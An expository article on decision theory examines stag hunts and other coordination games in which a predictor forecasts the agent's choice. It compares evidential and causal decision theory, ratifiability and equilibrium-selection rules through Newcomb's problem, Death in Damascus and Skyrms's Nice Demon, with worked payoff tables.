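# Stag hunts and other coordination games when a predictor forecasts the player's choice

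## Coordination games, predictors and the rules for choosing

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the others, and there is more than one way to match. Driving is the usual example, since it works whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. In the stag hunt, one way of matching is better for everybody and the other is safer. Economists and political scientists use it to model team production, public goods and arms races, where an effort is worthwhile only if enough others make it too.

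Decision theorists study related puzzles in which the other party is a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. The agent's payoff depends on both the forecast and the choice. If a predictor replaces the second hunter, the stag hunt becomes a problem about one person's choice, and the usual reasons for preferring stag or hare may no longer apply.

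### The stag hunt

Rousseau, in his *Discourse on Inequality*, imagined early humans hunting a deer. They could catch it only if every man kept to his post, but any man who saw a hare within reach would go after it and care little that his companions lost the deer. Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, gives a version with two hunters and numerical payoffs. The hunters choose at the same time, without talking. A hunter who goes for stag gets 4 if the other does the same and 0 if not. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 regardless.

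| | Other chooses stag | Other chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Hare** | c = 3 | d = 3 |

These are one hunter's payoffs, and the other hunter faces the same table. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in pure (unrandomised) choices, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second. In a third equilibrium, both hunters randomise, each choosing stag with probability 3/4.

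None of the refinements of Nash equilibrium, the extra conditions game theorists have proposed to rule out implausible equilibria, helps choose between the stag hunt's two pure equilibria. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, point out that strict equilibria satisfy all the established refinements. Choosing between them takes a further principle, and the search for one is called equilibrium selection. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two candidates, payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gave priority to payoff dominance.

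An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if no player does better in another equilibrium and at least one does worse there. In a symmetric game like this one, that means comparing a with d. Since 4 > 3, hunting stag together is payoff-dominant.

An equilibrium is risk-dominant if leaving it costs the players more than leaving the other one would, where the measure of cost is the product of their individual losses:

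- leaving stag: (a − c) × (a − c) = 1 × 1 = 1
- leaving hare: (d − b) × (d − b) = 3 × 3 = 9

So hare is risk-dominant. Because both players face the same table, the squares can be dropped, and the test is whether d − b exceeds a − c, or equivalently whether c + d exceeds a + b. Here c + d is 6 and a + b is 4. The test is therefore whether hare has the higher expected payoff against someone equally likely to choose stag or hare.

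How confident must a hunter be before stag is worth it? Let q be the hunter's credence (the probability the hunter assigns) that the other will choose stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of qa + (1 − q)b, and hare has qc + (1 − q)d. The two are equal when q(a − c) = (1 − q)(d − b), which gives the tipping credence:

q* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)) = 3 / (1 + 3) = 3/4

Stag is the better choice above 3/4, and hare is the better choice below it. In a symmetric game, hare is risk-dominant exactly when q* is greater than one half.

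The tension between the two criteria grows with the stakes. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would take a bet that pays you $10,000 if a particular person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is payoff-dominant, but the tipping credence is 0.9. They think many people would hesitate even if the two players could talk beforehand.

Laboratory subjects do not consistently follow either criterion. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments, three of which included a game equivalent to the one above once the payoffs are put on a common scale. In that game, 60% of subjects chose stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth, when the share in individual sessions ranged from none to all. Across the pooled data, stag became more common as 1 − q* grew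 (the paper calls this quantity the size of stag's basin of attraction), but neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance alone predicted behaviour. These results do not settle how people ought to play, but it would be hard to argue from them that either criterion is plain common sense.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected payoff

Nozick (1969) introduced the predictor to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, crediting the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose forecasts are almost certainly correct has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

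*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a predictor that needs no supernatural powers. It sorts people into categories and relies on the fact that one-boxing is probably more common in some categories than in others. The paper also assumes that the predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two, so the probability of a correct forecast, given either choice, is a single number p, the predictor's accuracy.

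Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there, which is an argument for taking both. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always get the million. Each argument corresponds to a way of computing expected payoff. Let K1 and K2 be the two possible forecasts, and let u(A, K) be what the agent gets from option A under forecast K.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to choose the option with the highest expected payoff given that the agent chooses it:

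V(A) = P(K1 | A) · u(A, K1) + P(K2 | A) · u(A, K2)

Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to judge an option by what it would bring about. The agent's choice cannot alter a forecast that the predictor has already made, so the probabilities of the forecasts stay the same from one option to the next:

U(A) = P(K1) · u(A, K1) + P(K2) · u(A, K2)

When p is 0.99, V is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher V whenever p is above 0.5005. U is exactly $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there.

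CDT is a family of theories. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, K would hold". David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead used descriptions of whatever the agent cannot influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions, and they agree about Newcomb's problem.

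Now let a predictor replace the second hunter. The agent gets a for stag if the predictor forecast stag, b for stag if it forecast hare, and so on through the same table. The formulas become:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | pa + (1 − p)b | qa + (1 − q)b |
| **Hare** | pd + (1 − p)c | qc + (1 − q)d |

The CDT column repeats the hunter's original calculation, except that q is now the agent's credence that the predictor forecast stag, so the tipping credence is still 3/4. The EDT column uses the predictor's accuracy instead of q.

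### The predictor as a player

Criteria like risk dominance apply to games, and a game needs a second player with its own payoffs. Weatherson credits William Harper with observing that many decision problems are better thought of as games, and writes Newcomb's problem as a game. The agent's payoffs are listed first, in thousands of dollars, and the predictor gets 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one.

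| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box** | 1000, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Two boxes** | 1001, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is the bottom-right cell. In every other cell, the agent or the predictor would do better by switching.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that players' choices in a game need only be causally independent, even if a player believes they are correlated. This answers the objection that an agent and a predictor aren't playing a proper game because the forecast is correlated with the agent's choice. In Harper's example, the first player gets 3 or 0 from option A and 10 or 2 from option B, depending on the second player's move. The second player gets 10 for the move that matches the first player's choice and 1 for the other move. Suppose the first player is certain that the second will make the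 matching move. Option A then leads to 3 and option B to 2, so an evidential theorist takes A. Harper takes B because the first player's choice has no effect on the second player's move, and B gives more than A whichever move that is (10 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0). An evidential theorist will dispute this verdict, but the point about independence doesn't depend on it, since a forecast can be reliable even when the agent can't influence it.

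The predictor's payoffs are the modeller's choice. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) notes that much of the literature treats the problem as a game so that the predictor can be an antagonist, for instance one whose utility is the negative of the agent's. Such a predictor would forecast two boxes every time, because an empty opaque box costs the agent a million under either choice. The payoffs of 1 and 0 stipulate a predictor that wants nothing except to be right. On that stipulation the predicted stag hunt is this game:

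| | Forecast: stag | Forecast: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |

The game has the same two pure equilibria as before. Stag is still payoff-dominant, because the agent prefers it and the predictor is indifferent between the two. Hare is still risk-dominant, because the product of the players' losses is 1 × 1 for deviating from stag and 3 × 1 for deviating from hare. The game also meets all eight of Weatherson's conditions for a stag hunt, though two of the conditions on the second player hold only with equality.

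Risk dominance does depend on the stipulation, however. When the predictor receives equal rewards for both correct forecasts, those rewards cancel out of the comparison and only the agent's payoffs matter. But if the predictor receives 4 for correctly forecasting stag and 1 for correctly forecasting hare, the products become 1 × 4 and 3 × 1, so stag is risk-dominant even though the agent's payoffs have not changed.

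### Ratifiable options

To sort predictor problems one more concept is necessary. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, introduced it in 1983 in the hope of reaching the causal theorists' answer to Newcomb's problem by evidential means. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. The test has two steps. First suppose that you choose A, and adjust your beliefs about the forecast accordingly. Then, keeping those adjusted beliefs, compare A with each alternative B:

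U(B | A) = P(K1 | A) · u(B, K1) + P(K2 | A) · u(B, K2)

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Harper uses the same definition.

In the predicted stag hunt, an agent who supposes that she chooses stag assigns probability p to a stag forecast. Stag is ratifiable if p is at least q*, which is 3/4. If she supposes that she chooses hare, the probability of a stag forecast is 1 − p, so hare is ratifiable if 1 − p is at most 3/4, which means p is at least 1/4. Both options are therefore ratifiable against a predictor who is right nine times in ten, but only hare is ratifiable against one who is right six times in ten.

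When the predictor is nearly perfect, an option is ratifiable if it has the higher payoff when the predictor has forecast that option. The first option is therefore ratifiable if a − c is positive, and the second if d − b is positive.

| Problem | a − c | d − b | Ratifiable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (one box, two boxes) | −1,000 | +1,000 | two boxes |
| Death in Damascus (Damascus, Aleppo) | −100 | −100 | none |
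| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | +1 | +3 | both |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option. A person who decides to take one box gets good evidence that the million is there, and on that evidence would do $1,000 better by taking both. Deciding to take both boxes gives no such reason to switch.

In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, a man in Damascus knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is very good at forecasting where people will be, and goes to the city where he expects to find the man. Harper assigns −100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve. Deciding to stay is evidence that Death will be in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better, and deciding on Aleppo makes Damascus look better, so neither choice is ratifiable. EDT rates the two options as equally bad and yields no paradox. If the man can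 toss a coin and Death cannot foresee how it lands, tossing it is ratifiable, with an expected payoff of −50. But Skyrms warns against taking this way out for granted, because randomising may carry a penalty and the predictor may be able to forecast its outcome too.

Coordination games have two. Each option, once chosen, is evidence of the forecast under which it is the better one.

### Why only coordination games need a selection rule

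The argument over Newcomb's problem is about whether the agent should count the choice as evidence or only as a cause. Under CDT, only one option is ratifiable, so the agent takes it. In Death in Damascus, each pure choice undermines itself, so a causal theorist has to explain how any of them could be rational. No pure option is ratifiable, but if the agent can randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee, game theory gives a single equilibrium. Equilibrium selection becomes an issue only when two options are both ratifiable, because ratifiability can't decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the case of several ratifiable options as an open problem, along with the case of none.

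Skyrms gives another reason to think that the coordination cases are the hard ones. An agent who knows that she will end up maximising causal expected utility also knows that she will choose a ratifiable option. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so she is certain that she will take both boxes, and EDT and CDT then no longer differ. In a coordination game both options are ratifiable, so she can't infer which one she will choose.

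Harper proposes breaking the deadlock by choosing the ratifiable option with the highest unconditional U. In the stag hunt, that means choosing stag if q is above 3/4. The problem is that q depends on what the agent expects herself to do, because the forecast is about her own choice. If the predictor is right nine times in ten and she thinks she will choose stag with probability s, then q = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), which is above 3/4 when s is a little over 0.81. Under Harper's rule, an agent who is already fairly sure that she will hunt stag should therefore hunt it, while one who is evenly undecided should take the hare.

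Two rules borrowed from game theory do not need q. The payoff-dominance rule is to choose the ratifiable option that has the highest payoff when the predictor forecasts it correctly, which here is stag (4 against 3). The risk-dominance rule is to choose whichever of two ratifiable options has the larger sum of payoffs over the two possible forecasts, which here is hare (6 against 4). On the permissive view, there is no such rule, and the agent may rationally choose either option even though the two are not tied.

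## A stag hunt against a reliable predictor

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever option the agent chooses, and that the payoffs are the same as the two hunters faced: 4 for stag after a stag forecast, 0 for stag after a hare forecast, and 3 for hare after either. Both options are ratifiable. Several causal decision theorists hold theories on which the agent should choose hare, even though people who choose stag nearly always get 4 and people who choose hare always get 3. Their reasons have little to do with the one chance in a hundred of getting 0.

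### Where causal theorists part ways

In Newcomb's problem, one option pays more under each forecast, and all causal theorists take it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, defines a causal theory as one on which the first option is right if the choice has no influence on the forecast, a > c and b > d. A stag hunt doesn't meet that condition, because a > c but d > b, and Weatherson finds four different views in the literature about what to do there.

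Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, and Johan Gustafsson compare a with d, the payoffs of the two correct forecasts. EDT makes the same comparison when the predictor is nearly perfect. Four others add up each row of the table and compare a + b with c + d: Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*; Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020); Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*; and David Barnett. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, and Jack Spencer permit either option whenever each is better if it was forecast. For James Joyce, the answer depends on how likely the agent thinks it is, when she starts to deliberate, that she will choose stag.

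| View | What decides | Verdict for 4, 0, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | a = 4 against d = 3 | stag |
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | a = 4 against d = 3, both options being ratifiable | stag |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | a + b = 4 against c + d = 6 | hare |
| Spencer, Fusco | nothing further | either |
| Joyce | the agent's starting credence | stag if it is high enough, otherwise hare |

### The case for stag

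EDT gives stag an expected payoff of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, against 3 for hare. Choosing stag is very strong evidence that the predictor forecast stag, and under that forecast the agent gets 4. As p approaches 1, the weight on the payoffs for wrong forecasts (b and c) approaches 0 in both formulas, leaving only a and d.

Causal theorists complain that EDT tells people to manage the news, which Gallow describes as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. The complaint is easy to support in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box costs the agent $1,000 under either forecast. Hunting stag, by contrast, leaves her worse off than hunting hare only if the forecast was hare, in which case she loses 3. If the forecast was stag, she gains 1, and once she has decided on stag she has good reason to think that the forecast was stag.

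Arntzenius has a more exact objection to EDT. His maxim, named after Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing, is that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. His principle of Weak Desire Reflection makes part of this precise. If the only change between now and later is that an agent learns more, her present desire for an option should equal the average of the desires she expects to have for it later. To support the principle, he imagines a friend who shares the agent's beliefs and desires, learns something she doesn't know, and may tell her only what to do. She should take the friend's advice, and her better-informed future self is like that friend.

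EDT violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, Mary can take only box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or both box A and box B, which holds $1. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so EDT values box A alone at $9 and both boxes at $2. Suppose that Mary types in her choice and then sees what the boxes contain before anyone acts on it, by which time she is no longer quite sure what she typed. She knows before she types that, whether she sees $10 or nothing in box A, she will hope that she typed "both".

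The argument from the friend's advice is much weaker in the stag hunt. A friend who has seen the forecast will advise stag after a stag forecast and hare after a hare forecast, so better-informed advice does not always favour one option. An evidentialist who thinks she is equally likely to hunt stag or hare still violates Weak Desire Reflection, because she values stag at 3.96 now but expects to value it at 2, on average, once she knows the forecast. If she is nearly sure that she will hunt stag, however, the two figures are almost the same. Mary, by contrast, can foresee that she will prefer both boxes even if she is nearly sure that she will take Box A.

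Arntzenius also arrives at stag, using what he calls deliberational decision theory. The agent starts with some credence that she will hunt stag and works out the causal expected payoff U of each option. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will take whichever option does better than her current mixture of the two, revises her credence about the forecast to match, and repeats the process until her credences stop changing. If her rule for revising is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such resting point, or equilibrium. The stag hunt has three: she is sure of stag (with an expected payoff of 3.96), sure of hare (3), or undecided, with a credence of exactly 3/4 in a stag forecast (3).

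Someone who actually deliberated like this could end up in one of the worse equilibria because of where she started, which Arntzenius thinks would be "a bit unfortunate" for an ideally rational person. He therefore treats the process as an aid to understanding and says that an ideally rational person is already in equilibrium. He also requires that no other equilibrium have a higher expected utility than hers, so in the stag hunt she must be sure that she will hunt stag. Gustafsson reaches the same verdict while defending ratificationism, the view that a rational choice must be ratifiable, against Andy Egan's counterexamples.

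That added condition is hard to justify on causal grounds. It ranks 3.96 above 3, but the first figure depends mostly on what the agent gets after a stag forecast, and the second on what she gets after a hare forecast. She has no control over which forecast the predictor made. The no-regrets maxim can't support the condition either, because an agent who is sure of hare has nothing to regret. A causal theorist who won't take one box for the sake of good news therefore needs to explain why good news should count here.

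Arntzenius could reply in two ways. First, he makes the comparison only after applying the causal test, so it never leads to an option that the agent would regret, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Second, his theory evaluates the credences an agent has about her own acts at the end of deliberation, not the acts themselves (he admits that this is odd), and it can rank two such states of mind without pretending that she can choose a forecast. These replies keep the condition from giving bad results in other cases, but they don't explain why the richer equilibrium is the rational one. On that point Arntzenius offers little beyond the remark about misfortune.

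A separate objection is to his use of mixed decisions, in which the agent ends up with an intermediate credence in each option. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the idea depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utilities in many of the cases it was meant to solve. Even if that is right, the verdict on the stag hunt holds, because the best equilibrium there is a pure choice.

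### The case for hare

Wedgwood takes his title from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes the trouble had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people do not get to decide such things, only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood reads "the time" as the state of nature, meaning everything about the situation that the agent cannot influence. In the stag hunt, this is the forecast. He thinks the right choice is whichever option is best in the actual state, however good or bad that state is. An agent who doesn't know the actual state should therefore consider only how much better or worse each option is than the other within each state.

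On this view EDT's comparison of a with d is a mistake, because 4 and 3 are payoffs in different states. Wedgwood points out that CDT already works with differences inside states. In the stag hunt, this shows up when one subtracts the causal expected payoff of hare from that of stag:

U(stag) − U(hare) = q(a − c) − (1 − q)(d − b)

Only the two margins appear on the right, 1 for stag after a stag forecast and 3 for hare after a hare forecast.

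Wedgwood departs from CDT by replacing q with the probability of each forecast given the agent's choice, as EDT does. He argues from an analogy with belief. You might have excellent evidence for the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", but it would be irrational to believe it, because believing it would make it false. So the probability that should guide a belief is the probability of the proposition on the supposition that you believe it. Wedgwood thinks choices work in much the same way.

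His theory combines the two ideas. For each forecast, take the midpoint between the payoffs of the two options and score each option by its distance from the midpoint. Wedgwood calls this score the option's comparative value. In the stag hunt the midpoints are 3.5 and 1.5, and the scores are:

| | Forecast: stag | Forecast: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Hare** | −0.5 | +1.5 |

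Then weight each score by the probability of the forecast given that option:

- stag: 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 2p − 1.5
- hare: 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2p − 0.5

With p at 0.99, stag scores 0.48 and hare scores 1.48, so Wedgwood's agent takes the hare.

Wedgwood devised the theory with other problems in mind. In one of Egan's counterexamples to CDT, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she is not a psychopath and −100 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. She is practically certain that only a psychopath would press. Under CDT, she should still press if she starts out confident enough that she is not a psychopath, though neither option is ratifiable. Under Wedgwood's theory, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so she should not press. He and Egan think any sensible person would make that choice. This is some evidence for the method, but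 not for its verdict on the stag hunt, where each option is ratifiable and intuition is much less one-sided.

#### Why accuracy cancels out

Hare's lead over stag in the two formulas above is exactly 1, whatever the value of p. The same thing happens with any payoffs. Write the two scores in general form:

- stag: ½[p(a − c) − (1 − p)(d − b)]
- hare: ½[p(d − b) − (1 − p)(a − c)]

Subtracting the first score from the second leaves ½[(d − b) − (a − c)], which does not depend on p, because a more accurate predictor raises both scores by the same amount. The agent should therefore take the hare if d − b exceeds a − c, or equivalently if c + d exceeds a + b. Weatherson notes that the sums are only a convenient notation and that the philosophical motivation lies in the margins, d − b and a − c.

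This is also the test for risk dominance in the predicted game, because the predictor loses 1 by leaving either equilibrium, so only the agent's margins need comparing. The match depends on the predictor having the same stake in both forecasts. Unequal stakes can make stag risk-dominant, but Wedgwood's formula would still favour hare because it doesn't include the predictor's payoffs.

The cancellation requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both options. Suppose it is right about 95% of the people who choose stag but only 40% of the people who choose hare. Stag then scores 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.40, and hare scores 0.40 × 1.5 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, so stag scores higher even though hare has the larger margin. With these payoffs, this happens only when the predictor's accuracy for stag exceeds its accuracy for hare by more than 50 percentage points.

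"Risk dominance" is a slightly misleading label here. A hunter who knows nothing about the other hunter may take the hare to avoid a serious chance of getting 0. Against this predictor, the chance of getting 0 by choosing stag is one in a hundred, and Wedgwood's preference for hare would be just as strong if it were one in a million. So the verdict has to come from the claim that margins are what matter, not from caution.

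#### Does the size of the margin matter?

By Wedgwood's standard for the objectively right choice, stag and hare do equally well, because whichever the agent chooses is the better option for the actual forecast with probability p. They differ in how much worse the other option would have been. Wedgwood considers a pair of options with this structure, each almost certain to be best if chosen, one by a little and the other by a lot. A rule that only minimised regret (the shortfall from the best available payoff) would treat the two as equal, and he thinks this would leave out an obvious reason to favour the one with the larger margin. Measuring from his midpoint counts both how far an option beats the alternative and how far it falls short.

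Gallow gives a fuller rationale by distinguishing two kinds of good news that an act can bring. An act can indicate that the world is good in ways the agent can't control, or that the act is in a position to make the world better. Only the second kind counts in favour of the act. In the stag hunt, an agent who learns that she will hunt stag can expect 4, but she would have got 3 by taking the hare, so hunting stag improves matters by 1. If she learns that she will take the hare, she can expect 3, and hunting stag would have given her nothing under a hare forecast, so taking the hare improves matters by 3.

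Barnett's and Podgorski's theories give the same verdict in two-option cases. The title of Barnett's paper, *Graded Ratifiability*, suggests treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. Against a nearly perfect predictor, both options pass the test for ratifiability, but stag passes by about 1 and hare by about 3. Podgorski wants to keep the causal theorist's dominance reasoning, and with it the usual verdict on Newcomb's problem, while avoiding the counterexamples to CDT.

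An evidentialist can accept all of Gallow's accounting and still ask why it should outweigh the agent's expecting 4 from one choice and 3 from the other. The reply has to be the one causal theorists give about Newcomb's problem, that the agent could not have brought about the more generous forecast. That reply won't persuade anyone who finds it unconvincing in Newcomb's problem, and even those who accept it there need a further argument here, because in the stag hunt no option is better under both forecasts.

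#### Objections from larger and smaller menus

Theories of this kind face a familiar objection that they violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not reverse the ranking of the first two. Wedgwood himself gives an example in which boxes A, B and C contain $0, $2,000 and $0 in the first state of nature, and $900, $0 and $1,800 in the second. Choosing A or B makes the second state 90% likely, and choosing C makes the first state 90% likely. If only two boxes are on offer, his theory favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, at least one of those preferences has to change.

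Wedgwood replies that no agent is ever in two of these situations at once. An agent choosing among three boxes needs a consistent ranking of those three, and his theory supplies one. The ranking need not stay the same after someone takes a box away, since on his view an option's value consists in how it compares with the others available.

A more awkward problem is which options to count as available. Wedgwood notes that people always have many terrible options, and that if the benchmark is the average payoff of every option, these will lower it and may reverse a verdict. This can happen in the stag hunt. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent has extra options that all pay the same terrible amount under both forecasts. With one such option, hare's lead over stag shrinks from 1 to 1/3. With two they are tied, and with three stag leads by 1/5. As the number grows, the comparison approaches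 EDT's comparison of a with d, so with enough such options Wedgwood's verdict would match EDT's.

To fix this, he leaves out any option that the agent is virtually certain never to take and any option that another dominates. This removes the dreadful options, so the theory recommends hare again. He calls the theory a first attempt, though, and sketches two ways of setting the benchmark without choosing between them. The theory gives a definite recommendation in a two-option stag hunt, but that recommendation depends on a prior judgement that there are only two options to consider.

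#### The price of a stable verdict

The comparison of a + b with c + d doesn't contain q, so its advice stays the same as the agent makes up her mind. This is one attraction it has over orthodox CDT, whose advice switches at the tipping credence and so can change merely because she has become more confident about what she will do.

This stability requires giving up the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose that two options are equally good if some proposition is false, and that the agent's choice has no influence on whether it is true. The principle then requires her to rank the options as she would if the proposition were true. Wedgwood's theory violates this principle in a variant of the stag hunt. Suppose an official decided yesterday whether to hold the hunt, and the agent gets 3 whatever she does if there is no hunt. The official held it for 90% of the people who choose stag and 10% of the people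 who choose hare. If the hunt is held, the predictor is perfect, and the theory favours hare because its expected margin is 3, compared with 1 for stag. But when the agent doesn't know whether the hunt is held, the expected margins are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for stag and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for hare, so the theory recommends stag.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow accepts that stability and the Sure Thing Principle conflict. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, but he argues that, given some minimal assumptions, anyone who keeps it has to accept unstable advice. His argument shows that the violation is not just a mistake in one particular formula. Theorists have to choose between two attractive conditions, and someone who finds the Sure Thing Principle more compelling can use the same argument to reject stability.

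### When the predictor is less accurate

Unlike the views that favour stag, comparing margins gives the same answer at every level of accuracy. EDT and the payoff-dominance rule both favour stag when the predictor is nearly perfect, but they do so for different reasons, and the difference shows only when the predictor is less accurate.

EDT supposes each choice in turn, whereas the test for whether stag is ratifiable supposes throughout that the agent chooses stag. That gives two thresholds, the second of which is the tipping credence again:

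- EDT favours stag if p > (c − b) / ((a − d) + (c − b))
- stag is ratifiable if p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, both thresholds are 3/4. They match because c and d are equal. Hare yields 3 whatever the forecast, so its expected payoff is the same whether the agent supposes that she chooses it or considers it as an alternative. EDT therefore switches from hare to stag at the point where stag becomes ratifiable.

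Now let hare pay slightly more when the predictor gets it wrong. Take a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 7. This is still a stag hunt in which stag is payoff-dominant (10 against 7) and hare is risk-dominant (15 against 10). The working is as follows:

- Given stag, the agent can expect 10p. Given hare, she can expect 7p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − p. EDT favours stag when 11p > 8, so its threshold is 8/11, or about 0.727.
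- On the supposition that she chooses stag, hare would give her 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. Stag is ratifiable when 9p ≥ 7, so its threshold is 7/9, or about 0.778.

For predictors that do better than chance, the verdicts are:

| Accuracy | Ratifiable options | EDT | Payoff-dominance rule | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 8/11 | hare | hare | hare | hare |
| 8/11 to 7/9 | hare | stag | hare | hare |
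| above 7/9 | both | stag | stag | hare |

The middle row, where p = 3/4, resembles Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist hunts stag because she expects 7.5 from it and only 7.25 from hare. Once she has decided on stag, though, she must think it 75% likely that the predictor forecast stag, and given that probability, hare would have an expected payoff of 7.75. Like a one-boxer, she follows EDT while foreseeing that the other option would be better. An agent who settles on hare doesn't have this problem, because her expected payoff from switching to stag would be only 2.5.

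Some people who use the concept of ratifiability think that a rational choice can be unratifiable. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) defends an unratifiable choice in Death in Damascus because the option that then looks better is also unratifiable. That defence won't help the evidentialist at p = 3/4, because hare is ratifiable. She also violates a principle, discussed by Joyce (2009), that nobody can rationally choose an option they would regret if they have an alternative they would not regret. She will answer that foreseen regret of this sort is no reason against a choice that she expects to have a higher payoff, and the argument then becomes the familiar one about Newcomb's problem.

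Swapping the values of c and d, so that hare pays 7 after a wrong forecast and 8 after a right one, also swaps the thresholds. Stag is now ratifiable from 8/11, but EDT does not favour it until 7/9. At p = 3/4 both options are ratifiable, and the expected payoff is 7.5 for stag and 7.75 for hare. The payoff-dominance rule still selects stag, because it is based only on the payoffs after a correct forecast, 10 against 8. Arntzenius's condition selects hare, because he ranks equilibria by expected utility, which includes the chance that the forecast is wrong. His condition and the payoff-dominance rule therefore select the same option only when the predictor is accurate enough that this chance does not change the ranking.

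## The Nice Demon: choices that depend on where deliberation starts

Orthodox CDT's advice depends on the agent's current credence about a forecast of her own choice. Two people with the same payoffs and the same predictor can therefore get opposite advice just because one is more confident that she will hunt stag. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden use the name Decision Dependence for the idea that what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. Causal theorists disagree about whether a good theory should allow this dependence in a coordination game.

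### An inferior option that confirms itself

Skyrms introduced the Nice Demon in 1982. The demon is a predictor who arranges things so that the agent receives a reward if its forecast of her choice is correct. The rewards are unequal:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |

If the agent is certain that the forecast is correct, both options are ratifiable. If she decides on A, she concludes that the predictor forecast A, in which case A pays 1 and B would have paid nothing. If she decides on B, she concludes that B pays 2 and A would have paid nothing.

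The payoff-dominance and risk-dominance rules agree here, unlike in the stag hunt. Both favour B, which has the higher payoff when correctly forecast (2 against 1) and the larger row sum. CDT can still favour A. When Skyrms returned to the case in 1990, he gave the agent a credence of 0.9 that the predictor had forecast A, which makes the causal expected payoff 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. EDT values A at 1 and B at 2, so it favours B whatever the agent expects to do.

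Skyrms used the case against an attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells had hoped that a sophisticated agent would learn so much about her own beliefs and desires while deliberating that her choice would give her no further evidence about the forecast. EDT and CDT would then agree by the time she acted. This fails in the Nice Demon case because the agent starts with zero credence in a wrong forecast and can't coherently raise it. If she did, a bettor could get from her, for free, a bet that pays $1 if the forecast is wrong, and later sell it back to her at a positive price. So when she finishes deliberating, A is still worth 1 and B is still worth 2 under EDT. If she has settled on A, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 under CDT. Skyrms adds that Jeffrey's side might respond by ruling out those starting credences for such an agent.

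### Deliberation in small steps

The deliberation that Arntzenius describes comes from Skyrms, who worked it out in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Let s be the agent's credence that she will hunt stag. Against a perfect predictor, s is also her credence in a stag forecast, so on the usual payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3 stag is worth 4s to her and hare is worth 3. She then works out the status quo, which is what she expects to get given her present uncertainty about what she will do:

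status quo = s · U(stag) + (1 − s) · U(hare)

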